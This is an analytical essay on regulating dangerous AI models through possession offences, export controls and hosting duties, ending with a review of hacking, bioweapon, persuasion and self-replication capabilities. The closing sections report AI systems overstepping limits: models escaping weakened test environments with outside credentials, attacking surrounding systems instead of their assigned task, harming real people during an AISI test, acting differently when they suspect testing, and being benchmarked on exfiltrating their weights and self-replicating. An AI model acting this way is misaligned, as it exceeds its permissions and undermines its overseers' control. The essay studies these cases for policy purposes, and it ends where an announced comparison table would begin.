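A model that takes up a terabyte needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so many businesses pay someone else to run it. The law could give these hosts the same duties as a developer that runs its own model. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) argues that companies that provide access to models are often best placed to act against misuse. But a host cannot stop an attacker who runs the model on his own chips, and a customer it turns away may find a less careful host abroad.

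Controls on large data centres, like the chip controls described earlier, mainly affect people who want to run thousands of copies. A distribution site such as Hugging Face can delete a model. Determined users will then look for another copy, but casual users may not, much as foreigners settled for the version of Netscape's browser with weaker encryption.

Just Security objects that export controls on open models would require developers to check who was downloading them, which would end open access while doing little about domestic misuse. MacCarthy uses an analogy to gun control to answer the claim that nobody could enforce a ban on open weights. The analogy is fair in that a law can be useful even if some people evade it. But when the police seize a gun, one fewer gun is in circulation, whereas deleting one person's copy of a model does not affect the other copies.

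### American plans for Chinese models

Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight models, and American law cannot stop them. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 model attracted worldwide attention, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban importing AI technology from China or exporting it there. Critics warned that an American who downloaded a DeepSeek model could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill has not become law. It might have persuaded companies to avoid Chinese models, but a person planning an attack could have downloaded one with little risk of being caught.

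In July 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) said the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List. Americans need a licence to supply companies on the list, but the list doesn't forbid them to download what those companies publish. Z.ai has been on it since January 2025 and still released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes reports of another option, an order that would make American hosts of Chinese models liable and so would at least apply to companies the government can find.

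By November officials were considering a milder measure. According to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies say on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent, though it said it mostly uses American models and runs its few Chinese ones through American providers. It was unclear whether the plan had much support or would become a formal rule. Two House committee chairmen had already opened an inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese AI.

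Public disclosure might achieve the officials' aim of reducing American companies' dependence on Chinese suppliers, but it has no obvious effect on hackers, who would not publish a notice. China's draft export rules could do more to limit new open-weight models, because they would apply before developers publish the models. But ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that exporting a model is harder to define than exporting a metal ingot.

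### The case for publishing weights

Published weights let outsiders study a model directly, and AISI relies on them for some of its safety research. A hospital can run such a model on its own computers without sending patient records to another company. Users also don't have to worry that a provider will change or withdraw the model. National Law Review reports that after the American order shut down Fable 5, President Macron of France warned about the damage if the United States could "turn off the switch".

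A ban on open weights could leave a few companies and governments to decide who may use the best models and at what price. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that any company with servers can offer an open-weight model, and that competition pushes the price of using it towards the cost of computing. It proposes letting American developers cooperate on security without breaking competition law. In return, they would publish capable models on a schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

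Open models can also help defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack, the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified some of its work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. In a letter that month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban open weights. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and claimed that openness helps people find and fix vulnerabilities.

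Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite at least as likely. Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. The Hugging Face case is good evidence that defenders need models that will do security work. But if a provider approved trusted defenders before an emergency, it could also meet that need by giving them a closed model with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

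Much of the remaining dispute concerns *marginal risk*, the danger that a published model poses beyond that of closed models and other existing tools. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, assessed this risk in a 2024 report on open-weight models. It found too little evidence to justify restricting them at that time, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act.

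How much risk an open-weight release adds depends on the starting point for the comparison. Suppose 10% of attackers succeed at some task today, and each new open-weight model raises the rate by two percentage points. No single release looks serious, but after ten the rate is 30%. A developer deciding alone can reasonably consider only its own two points, because its rivals will publish anyway. A government that could hold back all ten models should consider the full 20 points, but no government has that power over both American and Chinese developers.

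## Objections to punishing harmless holders

A ban on holding a model's weights would make criminals of people who use the model to translate letters. Under the earlier test, their loss counts as lost lawful value, which a large enough harm can outweigh. Many criminal lawyers think this is incomplete because a court that convicts someone also blames him, and they doubt that anyone deserves blame for having something he would never misuse.

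In 2011 the English legal scholar Andrew Ashworth concluded that many "risk-based possession offences" are unfair. He used the term for offences that punish people for having a thing because it might lead to serious harm.

### Most holders will never do harm

If 10 people in 10,000 would misuse something, a possession offence treats the other 9,990 the same way as those 10. Since 2004 an adult in Britain who has a prohibited gun, such as a handgun, has faced at least five years in prison unless the court finds exceptional circumstances, and prosecutors don't have to prove any intent to use it. In *R v Howells* (1977), a man had an unlicensed revolver that he believed was an antique and so exempt from the licensing rules. It was a modern copy, and the Court of Appeal upheld his conviction.

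Supporters of possession offences can answer by comparing them to speed limits, which also bind skilled drivers who would be safe at higher speeds. The police cannot tell at a glance who is skilled, and every driver is safer when the others obey. Someone who ignores such a rule claims an exemption he would not want everyone else to have, which is wrong even if he hurts nobody.

That argument works well when obeying burdens people little, as with sarin, or when the government pays people for what they give up, as Australia did for guns. But it justifies only a modest punishment. A collector who keeps a banned pistol in a safe has done much the same kind of wrong as a speeding driver, and most speeding drivers get a fine.

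### A choice still lies between having and harming

In *Remote Harms and Non-constitutive Crimes* (2009), Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch asked when the law can fairly blame someone for a harm that will happen only if he or someone else makes a further choice. If the choice is the holder's own, he can still decide to hurt no one, and punishing him beforehand treats him as if he couldn't. If the choice is another person's, as when a shop sells a knife, the seller shares the blame only if he is a party to the crime, for instance because he knows what the customer intends.

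To convict someone of an attempt in England, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended the crime and did something "more than merely preparatory" towards it. A man who has only bought antifreeze to poison his wife has probably not gone far enough. But a possession offence can apply to someone who has done no more than that and intends no crime.

However, some things are dangerous whatever their holder decides to do with them. A virus can leak, a child can find a pistol, and a thief can steal either. The holder already creates these risks by keeping such a thing.

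Another reply is that once someone with sarin decides to use it, nobody may be able to stop him. But this supports taking the sarin away more than punishing him. A government could therefore seize banned things and punish only people who hide them or replace them after a warning.

Seizing files works poorly, so a ban on holding model weights would have to rely mostly on the threat of punishment, the part of such a ban that is hardest to justify for harmless holders.

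### Possession is easy to prove

Dubber (2001) argues in *Policing Possession* that possession has replaced vagrancy as the offence American police use to remove people they consider dangerous. Police searching for one thing may find something else that is illegal to possess, and the prosecutor then has little left to prove. Under the New York law he describes, a court could presume that a person in the same car or room as illegal drugs knowingly possessed them. Some states did not require prosecutors to show that the defendant knew he had anything.

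Ordinary defences may not help either. Dubber imagines a passenger who grabs a gun from under the driver's seat and shoots an armed carjacker in the leg. Self-defence excuses the shooting, but he is still guilty of possessing the gun without a licence.

His figures for New York State in 1998 show how much of the criminal justice system possession offences took up:

| New York State, 1998 | Number or share |
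|---|---|
| Possession offences in state law | 153 |
| Arrests for possession | 106,565 (17.9% of all arrests) |
| Cases that ended in a verdict by a judge or jury | 295 |
| Acquittals | 129 |
| People sent to prison or jail | 33,219 |

About one in five of all prison and jail sentences that year was for possession. Only one arrest in 361 led to a verdict, because nearly everyone else whom prosecutors pursued pleaded guilty. Courts acquitted the defendant in 44% of the cases that reached a verdict. People with a good defence are more likely to go to trial, so we can't infer that 44% of all defendants were innocent, but the figure suggests that going to trial was worthwhile.

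Dubber also argues that the people this system locked up were mostly poor and black. The American Civil Liberties Union (2013) later found that black Americans were almost four times as likely as white Americans to be arrested for possessing marijuana, although the two groups used it at similar rates.

The same ease of proof makes these offences useful to legislators, especially against crimes that are hard to detect in time. A legislature could remove many of the features Dubber objects to, such as presumptions and convictions without knowledge. But even under a well-drafted offence, the police still decide whom to search.

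For software, that means deciding whose devices to open. Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows border officers to make a traveller unlock a phone or laptop if they reasonably suspect it holds images of child sexual abuse. According to the government's factsheet, officers in trials examined 44 devices with their owners' consent, and 70% provided useful intelligence, but only a third of that intelligence was relevant to child protection. The official scan looks only for known abuse images, which limits how far officers can go beyond their original suspicion. A search for banned model weights would need a similar limit, or it would give the police a reason to read almost anything on a computer.

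### Possession offences multiply

New York's 153 offences covered graffiti tools and devices that make taxi meters run fast, and Dubber notes that Louisiana banned possession of undersized catfish. Duff's *A Criminal Law for Citizens* mentions 1,750 new British offences of all kinds since 1997. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, for example, it is a crime to have an article in circumstances that raise a reasonable suspicion of a terrorist purpose. Prosecutors don't have to prove the purpose, and the defendant has to produce enough evidence to raise a doubt about it.

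A more recent British law also covers things that people acquired lawfully. Since 6 November 2026, it has been a crime in England and Wales to possess certain pornographic images, including realistic ones of strangulation. IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* explains that the Ministry of Justice treats possession as a continuing act, so people who had saved such images earlier had to delete them. A ban on possessing model weights could likewise require everyone who had already downloaded them to delete them.

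The American philosopher Douglas Husak proposed limits in *Overcriminalization* (2008). He would let the state punish someone for creating a risk only if four conditions hold:

- The risk is substantial.
- The ban actually makes the harm less likely.
- The state could also punish someone for causing that harm directly and on purpose.
- The person is to blame for the risk.

These limits answer the complaint that possession offences can multiply without end, if legislators respect them. A ban on private stocks of sarin easily meets the conditions. A ban on model weights that thousands of people have already copied could fail the second condition, because a determined attacker could still get them. Many harmless holders would also not meet the fourth condition.

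### The offences that Ashworth accepts

Ashworth makes two exceptions. One is for offences that require proof of a further intent, such as having poison in order to kill someone. A holder with that intent has already made the choice that Simester and von Hirsch care about, although he could still change his mind. Prosecutors need evidence of his plans, which protects collectors but lets a careful poisoner escape if he tells nobody.

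The other exception is for failing to safeguard a dangerous object. Someone who leaves a loaded pistol where children play is creating a risk now, and courts can judge his carelessness without guessing what he might do later.

Most existing rules for frontier developers put duties on companies instead of threatening individuals with prison, and the objections to these rules are weaker. A developer chooses to enter a risky business and can hire lawyers before it trains anything. Enforcement doesn't involve searching people in the street, and a regulator can inspect every frontier developer, which leaves less room for selective enforcement. A duty to guard weights against theft also fits Ashworth's second exception, because a developer with poor security is already creating the risk. Rules on hosted models do affect harmless customers, but wrongly refusing a customer's request does him much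 less harm than imprisoning him.

Duff warns, however, that non-criminal rules can be as burdensome as criminal ones and offer less protection. A criminal court requires public proof that someone did something wrong, while an official may not require it. Under the Fable 5 order, for example, Anthropic had to withdraw two models before any court had considered the matter. *Defending the Criminal Law* proposes the modest rule that the protections of a criminal trial must apply where conduct is criminal and the consequences are punitive. Heavy fines on a developer might not count as criminal under that rule, but a law under which its managers could also be imprisoned clearly would.

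### Laws against hacking tools

Legislators have already faced these problems with programs for breaking into computers. Security consultants test their clients' networks with much the same tools that criminals use, so a ban on every program that can break in would also take away the consultants' tools.

Under Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, countries are to make it a crime to produce, sell, obtain or possess a program "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as illegal access to a computer. The person must also intend someone to use it for such an offence. Article 6 expressly excludes authorised testing and the protection of computers, and countries may opt out of the possession offence.

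The drafters considered covering only programs made exclusively for crime, but thought an exclusively criminal purpose would be too hard to prove. They also rejected covering every program a criminal might use. They expected the word "primarily" to exclude most dual-use tools. That word and the intent requirement together bring the possession offence within Ashworth's first exception.

Germany's version, section 202c of its criminal code, alarmed security researchers when it took effect in 2007. It forbids preparing certain computer crimes by making, obtaining or passing on programs whose purpose is to commit them, but does not mention simply keeping such a program. Some developers took security tools offline or moved them abroad because they feared a court might infer a tool's purpose from what it could do.

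A security company's manager, a university teacher and a computer user challenged the law in the Federal Constitutional Court. In 2009 the court rejected their complaints as inadmissible because the law did not threaten their work. It held that the law covers a program only if someone wrote or changed it to commit these crimes and this aim is outwardly visible, for example in the program's design or marketing. A program that is merely suitable for crime is not covered. Someone who obtains real malware to test a client's defences also lacks the necessary intent.

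This reading protects harmless holders well, but it tests a tool's purpose, which is a poor guide to its danger. A general model that nobody built for hacking falls outside section 202c, even if it finds flaws better than any dedicated tool. A developer who further trained the same model on stolen passwords and attack code and advertised it to criminals could be guilty.

### Britain's ban on AI image generators

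Images of child sexual abuse were already illegal in Britain, including those made with AI, but the models that criminals adapt to produce them were not. Offenders train ordinary image models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and some sell the results. According to the government's factsheet, the Internet Watch Foundation found a web page with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

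Parliament responded with section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a thing "made or adapted" for creating such images. A thing can be a program, a file or an online service. The maximum sentence is five years. Unlike the Budapest Convention, the section does not require prosecutors to prove that a holder intended to make an image. He has a defence if he can prove that he didn't know what the thing was and had no reason to suspect it, or that someone sent it to him without his asking and he did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

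The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026, but most of it takes effect only on dates set by a minister. On 25 August, the government's legislation website still marked section 72 as not yet in force. The law firm DWF lists "image generators" among changes already in force that summer, but this may refer to a separate offence about intimate images of adults.

This offence is easier to justify than a ban on a general model. Training a model on abuse images shows what it is for, and almost nobody has a lawful use for the result. Suppose that 900 people misuse each kind of model. If 1,000 people hold the model trained on abuse images, a ban also affects 100 holders who don't misuse it. If a million people hold the general model, a ban also affects 999,100 such holders.

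The offence still burdens some of those 100. The Act protects the intelligence agencies, the communications regulator Ofcom and people who work to detect crime, and ministers can authorise other organisations to test models. An independent researcher without such permission might have no defence. Duff's worry about making defendants prove their innocence also applies, because someone who downloads a large collection of models may struggle to prove that he did not know what one of them was for.

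The government says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The wording supports this for a company that makes a general image model, even if some customers misuse it, because the company did not make the model for that purpose. Parliament did not make it an offence to possess a related kind of software, tools that make fake nude pictures. The government's summary of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists making, adapting and supplying these tools, but not possessing them.

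### Whether American law would treat weights as speech

In the United States, a ban on model weights could also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think that courts would probably protect the algorithms for training and running a model but not its weights. Engineers write algorithms as text and discuss them with one another, but a model's trillion learned weights instruct a machine, and nobody discusses them one by one.

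Mark and Scher rely partly on *Bernstein v. Department of State*, a challenge to the encryption controls of the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program without a licence. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that his source code, the version people can read, was protected speech. Mark and Scher read the decision as denying that protection to object code, the version a computer runs, and they compare model weights to object code. But the court stressed that its ruling was narrow, and the decision is not binding today.

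In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court held that code can be speech even if its purpose is to make a computer do something. But the court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A court could similarly treat model weights as speech and still allow limits on publishing them.

Mark and Scher also describe the view that a language model's function cannot be separated from expression, because its function is to produce language. They reject this view for model weights but think the First Amendment probably protects text that people create with a model. Peter Salib, an American law professor, argues instead that AI outputs are not protected speech. Opponents of a ban could add that researchers learn how models work by studying published weights. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,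 which wants governments to halt the development of more advanced AI, so he has a stake in finding such rules lawful.

Even if model weights count as speech, Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a licensing system for releasing models, provided it has procedural safeguards. Congress would probably have to pass a new law first. They expect a law that made AI research secret to be much harder to defend in court. Courts presume that a direct ban on publication is unconstitutional, so the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

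A ban on private possession also raises a constitutional problem in the United States. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a man for having obscene films at home, even though it could punish people for selling them. The Court added that its decision did not stop governments from banning possession of drugs, guns or stolen goods. Whether a state could punish possession of model weights might therefore depend on whether judges found them more like films or guns.

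In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin relied on *Stanley* to dismiss a charge against a man accused of possessing obscene AI-generated images of children at home. The government appealed, and other charges, including producing and distributing such images, remained. An American version of Britain's possession offence could face a similar challenge, even though the models it banned would have hardly any lawful use.

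## Four AI capabilities tested against the conditions

A judge who had to decide whether model weights are more like films or guns would need to know what the model can do. A model that breaks into company networks may be little help to someone trying to grow a virus, so anyone who proposes a ban has to argue for it one capability at a time. Most of the argument depends on six questions:

- Is misuse hard to detect in time?
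- Could the harm be catastrophic?
- Are the people responsible unable to pay for it?
- Does someone control a point through which users have to pass?
- Would a ban destroy little lawful use?
- Is the next-best tool much worse?

A yes to any of them favours a ban.

### Breaking into computer networks

The 32-step simulated attack that AISI used to compare open and closed models, called The Last Ones, targets a small, weakly defended company. It is one of AISI's *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model attacks without human help. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in April 2026, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. AISI later tested a newer version, which succeeded in six of ten. That version was also the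 first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial controls, which it did in three of ten attempts.

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The range imitates a company with secret research. It includes software that monitors for attacks, and it has no deliberately planted way in. AISI announced the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The run counts below come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

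| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in 12 runs don't prove that a model always succeeds, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row about one time in 20. Even at that rate, $168 an attempt would be cheap for a criminal.

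The test was in some ways easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error let the models reach internal systems more easily than AISI intended. But better tools, a bigger budget or a human helper might have improved the results, which AISI calls "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, warned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team.

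OpenAI had already reached a similar view of GPT-6 Astra. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them, all without human help. It also reaches the level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that it had.

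The evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) includes an attack that ran commands on a computer when its browser opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system. The results of an outside test were more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any "Elite" challenges.

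A security team has a fair chance of noticing such an attack, as Hugging Face did in July, but many small organisations don't have one. The usual damage is stolen data or money. Shutting down a power grid or many hospitals at once could be catastrophic, though success against one simulated plant doesn't show that anyone could do that to a whole country. Few criminals could compensate their victims for even the smaller kind of damage.

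The hosted provider is the control point. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test where people tried to trick models into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times with Astra would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Refusals alone are therefore a weak barrier, so it matters that OpenAI also runs separate classifiers and watches accounts for suspicious patterns.

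This control may not last long. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that AISI thinks open-weight models could have comparable abilities in 2027. For now, the next-best tool is much worse, at least on this test, since GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy.

The main argument against a ban, as in the dispute over Fable 5, is that defenders need the same skill. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 published software flaws in Anthropic's tests, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A Mozilla engineer quoted in the article says it roughly doubled the previous version's results on Firefox. Giving defenders such a model first helps only if they act quickly, and Haigh wants organisations to deal with known flaws within hours, not days.

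### Biological and chemical weapons

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a Massachusetts laboratory, attempting tasks that model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. The participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use.

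The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did so. One more success in the first group would have made the rates almost equal.

The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks afterwards, they estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62. People with models learned to grow cells about six days sooner on average, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

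These results are evidence against a very large effect on beginners in mid-2025. They are weaker evidence about a real attacker in late 2026, who would have better models but would also have to obtain the materials, set up a laboratory and join the steps together. Neither the trial nor OpenAI's early uplift study had a comparison group using an open-weight model.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for this danger, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. *Review of the CB risk determination* explains that a model is treated as having CB-1 capability if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain a known weapon and use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places that model at CB-1 but not CB-2, because its weaknesses still limit how far it can replace scarce experts.

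Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November, after asking teams of experts to work on difficult problems with the model's help. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the findings. Thirteen of the 16 participants who worked on viruses that infect bacteria said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how new its ideas were. The participants' own estimates of how much it helped are weak evidence. In the trial of beginners, people who used models came to think less of the models over the weeks.

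The trial and the CB-1 finding need not conflict, because Anthropic's models are newer and the company is deciding when to take precautions, which it can reasonably do before anyone has proved an effect. *Review of the CB risk determination* recommends that outside groups develop new CB-2 tests and assess the risk independently. That would help, because Anthropic both sets the threshold and judges whether its own product has crossed it.

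Most of the reasons for a ban apply strongly to AI help with biological weapons. An attacker can prepare in private, an epidemic could kill millions, and nobody could pay for the damage. Companies that host AI models can sometimes spot the preparations. Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Companies that make DNA to order can also stop an attacker by screening orders, even if the attacker runs a private copy of a model, though much of this screening is still voluntary.

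A ban on the dangerous topics would do less harm than a ban on hacking skills because fewer people need that knowledge, but it would still hurt vaccine developers. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut blocks on biology by about 85% because they were stopping harmless work, but kept blocking virology and toxicology. By November, biology questions blocked on Fable 5.2 went to an older model, Opus 5, so researchers blocked by mistake could still get some help. Others could apply for access to Mythos through a verification programme.

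### Persuasion

Persuading people is usually lawful, and charities, politicians and doctors all do it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders across four experiments and 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

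| Human persuaders | Average shift, compared with the control group | Further shift achieved by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters had several advantages. They chose the topics, had paid time to prepare, and could win up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

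AI seems to persuade better than the coached debaters by writing more, and faster. Its average message was 294 words long and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. This is worrying because it suggests that a persuader may gain little by being accurate.

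In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the conversation. A short-lived effect could still matter in the last days before an election, but participants were paid to have these conversations, while a voter can stop at any time.

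It is unclear whether AI persuasion could cause a catastrophe. A campaign that helped somebody seize power might, but nobody has measured what happens when rival campaigns use equally good models on the same voters. Misuse is hard to detect because a private message from a fraudster or a foreign agent can look like ordinary campaigning. Often the wrong is that the sender lies about who is behind the message, and a conduct rule against fraud or hidden sponsorship addresses that lie directly.

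A political party or company that breaks such a rule can usually pay a fine, but a foreign intelligence service will not. A provider can close accounts that run a covert campaign if it discovers who is behind them. It could also slow its model to human speed, but the model would then be much less useful for everything else. The study tested only closed models, so it does not show whether an attacker could do nearly as well with an open-weight one.

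### Acting and copying itself without direction

With the first three capabilities, legal authorities can look for a person who decided to do harm. When a model acts beyond its instructions, there may be no such person. Krook calls this the "responsibility gap". Punishment can deter only the people who train, run or use the model, and the developer usually has the most control.

The greatest worry is a model that copies itself onto computers its developer does not control. In April 2025, AISI published RepliBench, a set of tests for this ability. It divides the task into obtaining money and computing power, copying the weights out of the developer's systems, setting up the copy elsewhere, and keeping it running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models AISI tested, did well on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. But the models struggled to pass identity checks and to keep a copy running for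 long, and AISI concluded that they were not yet a credible threat.

In a report that December, AISI said two newer models had succeeded in more than 60% of its self-replication tests. It still thought an attempt was unlikely to work outside the laboratory, and it had seen no model try to self-replicate unprompted. Both results are old for this field. Models have since become much better at breaking into networks, which would help them copy out their weights, but this is only indirect evidence of whether they could complete the whole task.

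Tests of ability also don't show how often a model would go beyond its instructions in practice. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment, most of which a model could solve only by breaking out. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used login details or files outside the environment in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. OpenAI also found a large difference between its models. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the surrounding systems instead of its assigned task 56% of the time, and Astra never did.

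Unlike with the other capabilities, a developer can reduce this danger by changing how the model behaves, without making it less able. But the latest Claude models also said they suspected they were being tested more often than earlier ones did, so they may behave worse when they don't suspect it. Even if a model overstepped in only one run in a million, a billion runs would still produce 1,000 incidents.

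Even specialists have lost control of an experiment. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own hacking tests had gone well beyond their task and acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of them at the end of September, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring.

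Before a model escapes, its developer is an excellent control point because the developer holds the weights and can stop the model. After the escape, there would be nobody obvious to punish under a possession offence. The copy might be running on an account that the model opened with stolen details, without the knowledge of the account holder or the company renting out the computers. Rental companies are therefore useful gatekeepers, and the RepliBench results suggest that identity checks would be a real obstacle.

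A ban on models that *can* copy themselves would prevent a lot of lawful work, because many customers want agents that can do what copying requires, which is to rent a server, move files to it and keep a program running. A rule against letting a model copy and run its own weights without permission would hardly affect those customers.

### When a developer's threshold works as a ban

OpenAI's Critical level led the company to pause certain training for two weeks and hold back its largest run until 28 August, while it strengthened its protections after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI declared Astra Critical on 1 September but still released it two days later, with the safeguards that its framework required (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). In effect, OpenAI set the conditions for its own licence and then judged that it had met them.

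For most customers, the safeguards work as a ban on one use of the model. At first, only selected testers could use Astra for advanced hacking work, with other defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may also slow or stop customers' harmless tasks, including some unrelated to security.

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold also triggers safeguards instead of stopping a release. Those safeguards can fail because of an oversight as well as a clever attacker. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the chats went without those filters for 11 months. Contractors are easier to trace than anonymous customers, which limits the danger, but a licensed laboratory that left a freezer unlocked for that long would expect its regulator to inspect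 it.

CB-2 might lead to a real halt, but Anthropic has never said that a model reached it. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold once described help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, but now requires a model that could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, though the new wording sounds harder to meet.

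A similar dispute concerns a threshold for how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2, but objects to Anthropic's decision that it has not crossed this research threshold. He cites METR's estimate that AI was making research at the company about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly three times as fast. In its assessment of Opus 5.5, Anthropic looked for a sustained doubling. METR's estimate concerned a different internal model, so it cannot resolve the dispute, but it is close enough to a doubling that an outside judge would be useful.

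Persuasion has weaker limits. OpenAI removed it from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and now relies on rules about how customers may use its models. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025.

Neither of the two strictest decisions was triggered by a threshold. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to partners who would use it for defence. According to *Section 1* of an unofficial summary of the model's safety report, the company did this because of the model's hacking ability, though its own policy did not require it. Later in 2026, it postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve the security of its weights and its standards for how models behave. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that no incident had prompted the delay. The delay is the nearest thing to a ban on making a model, but Anthropic can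 end it at any time.

### The four capabilities compared

In the table, "holds" means the condition favours banning the capability. The entries are judgements about the evidence in late 2026, and those that depend on the next-best tool could change within months.

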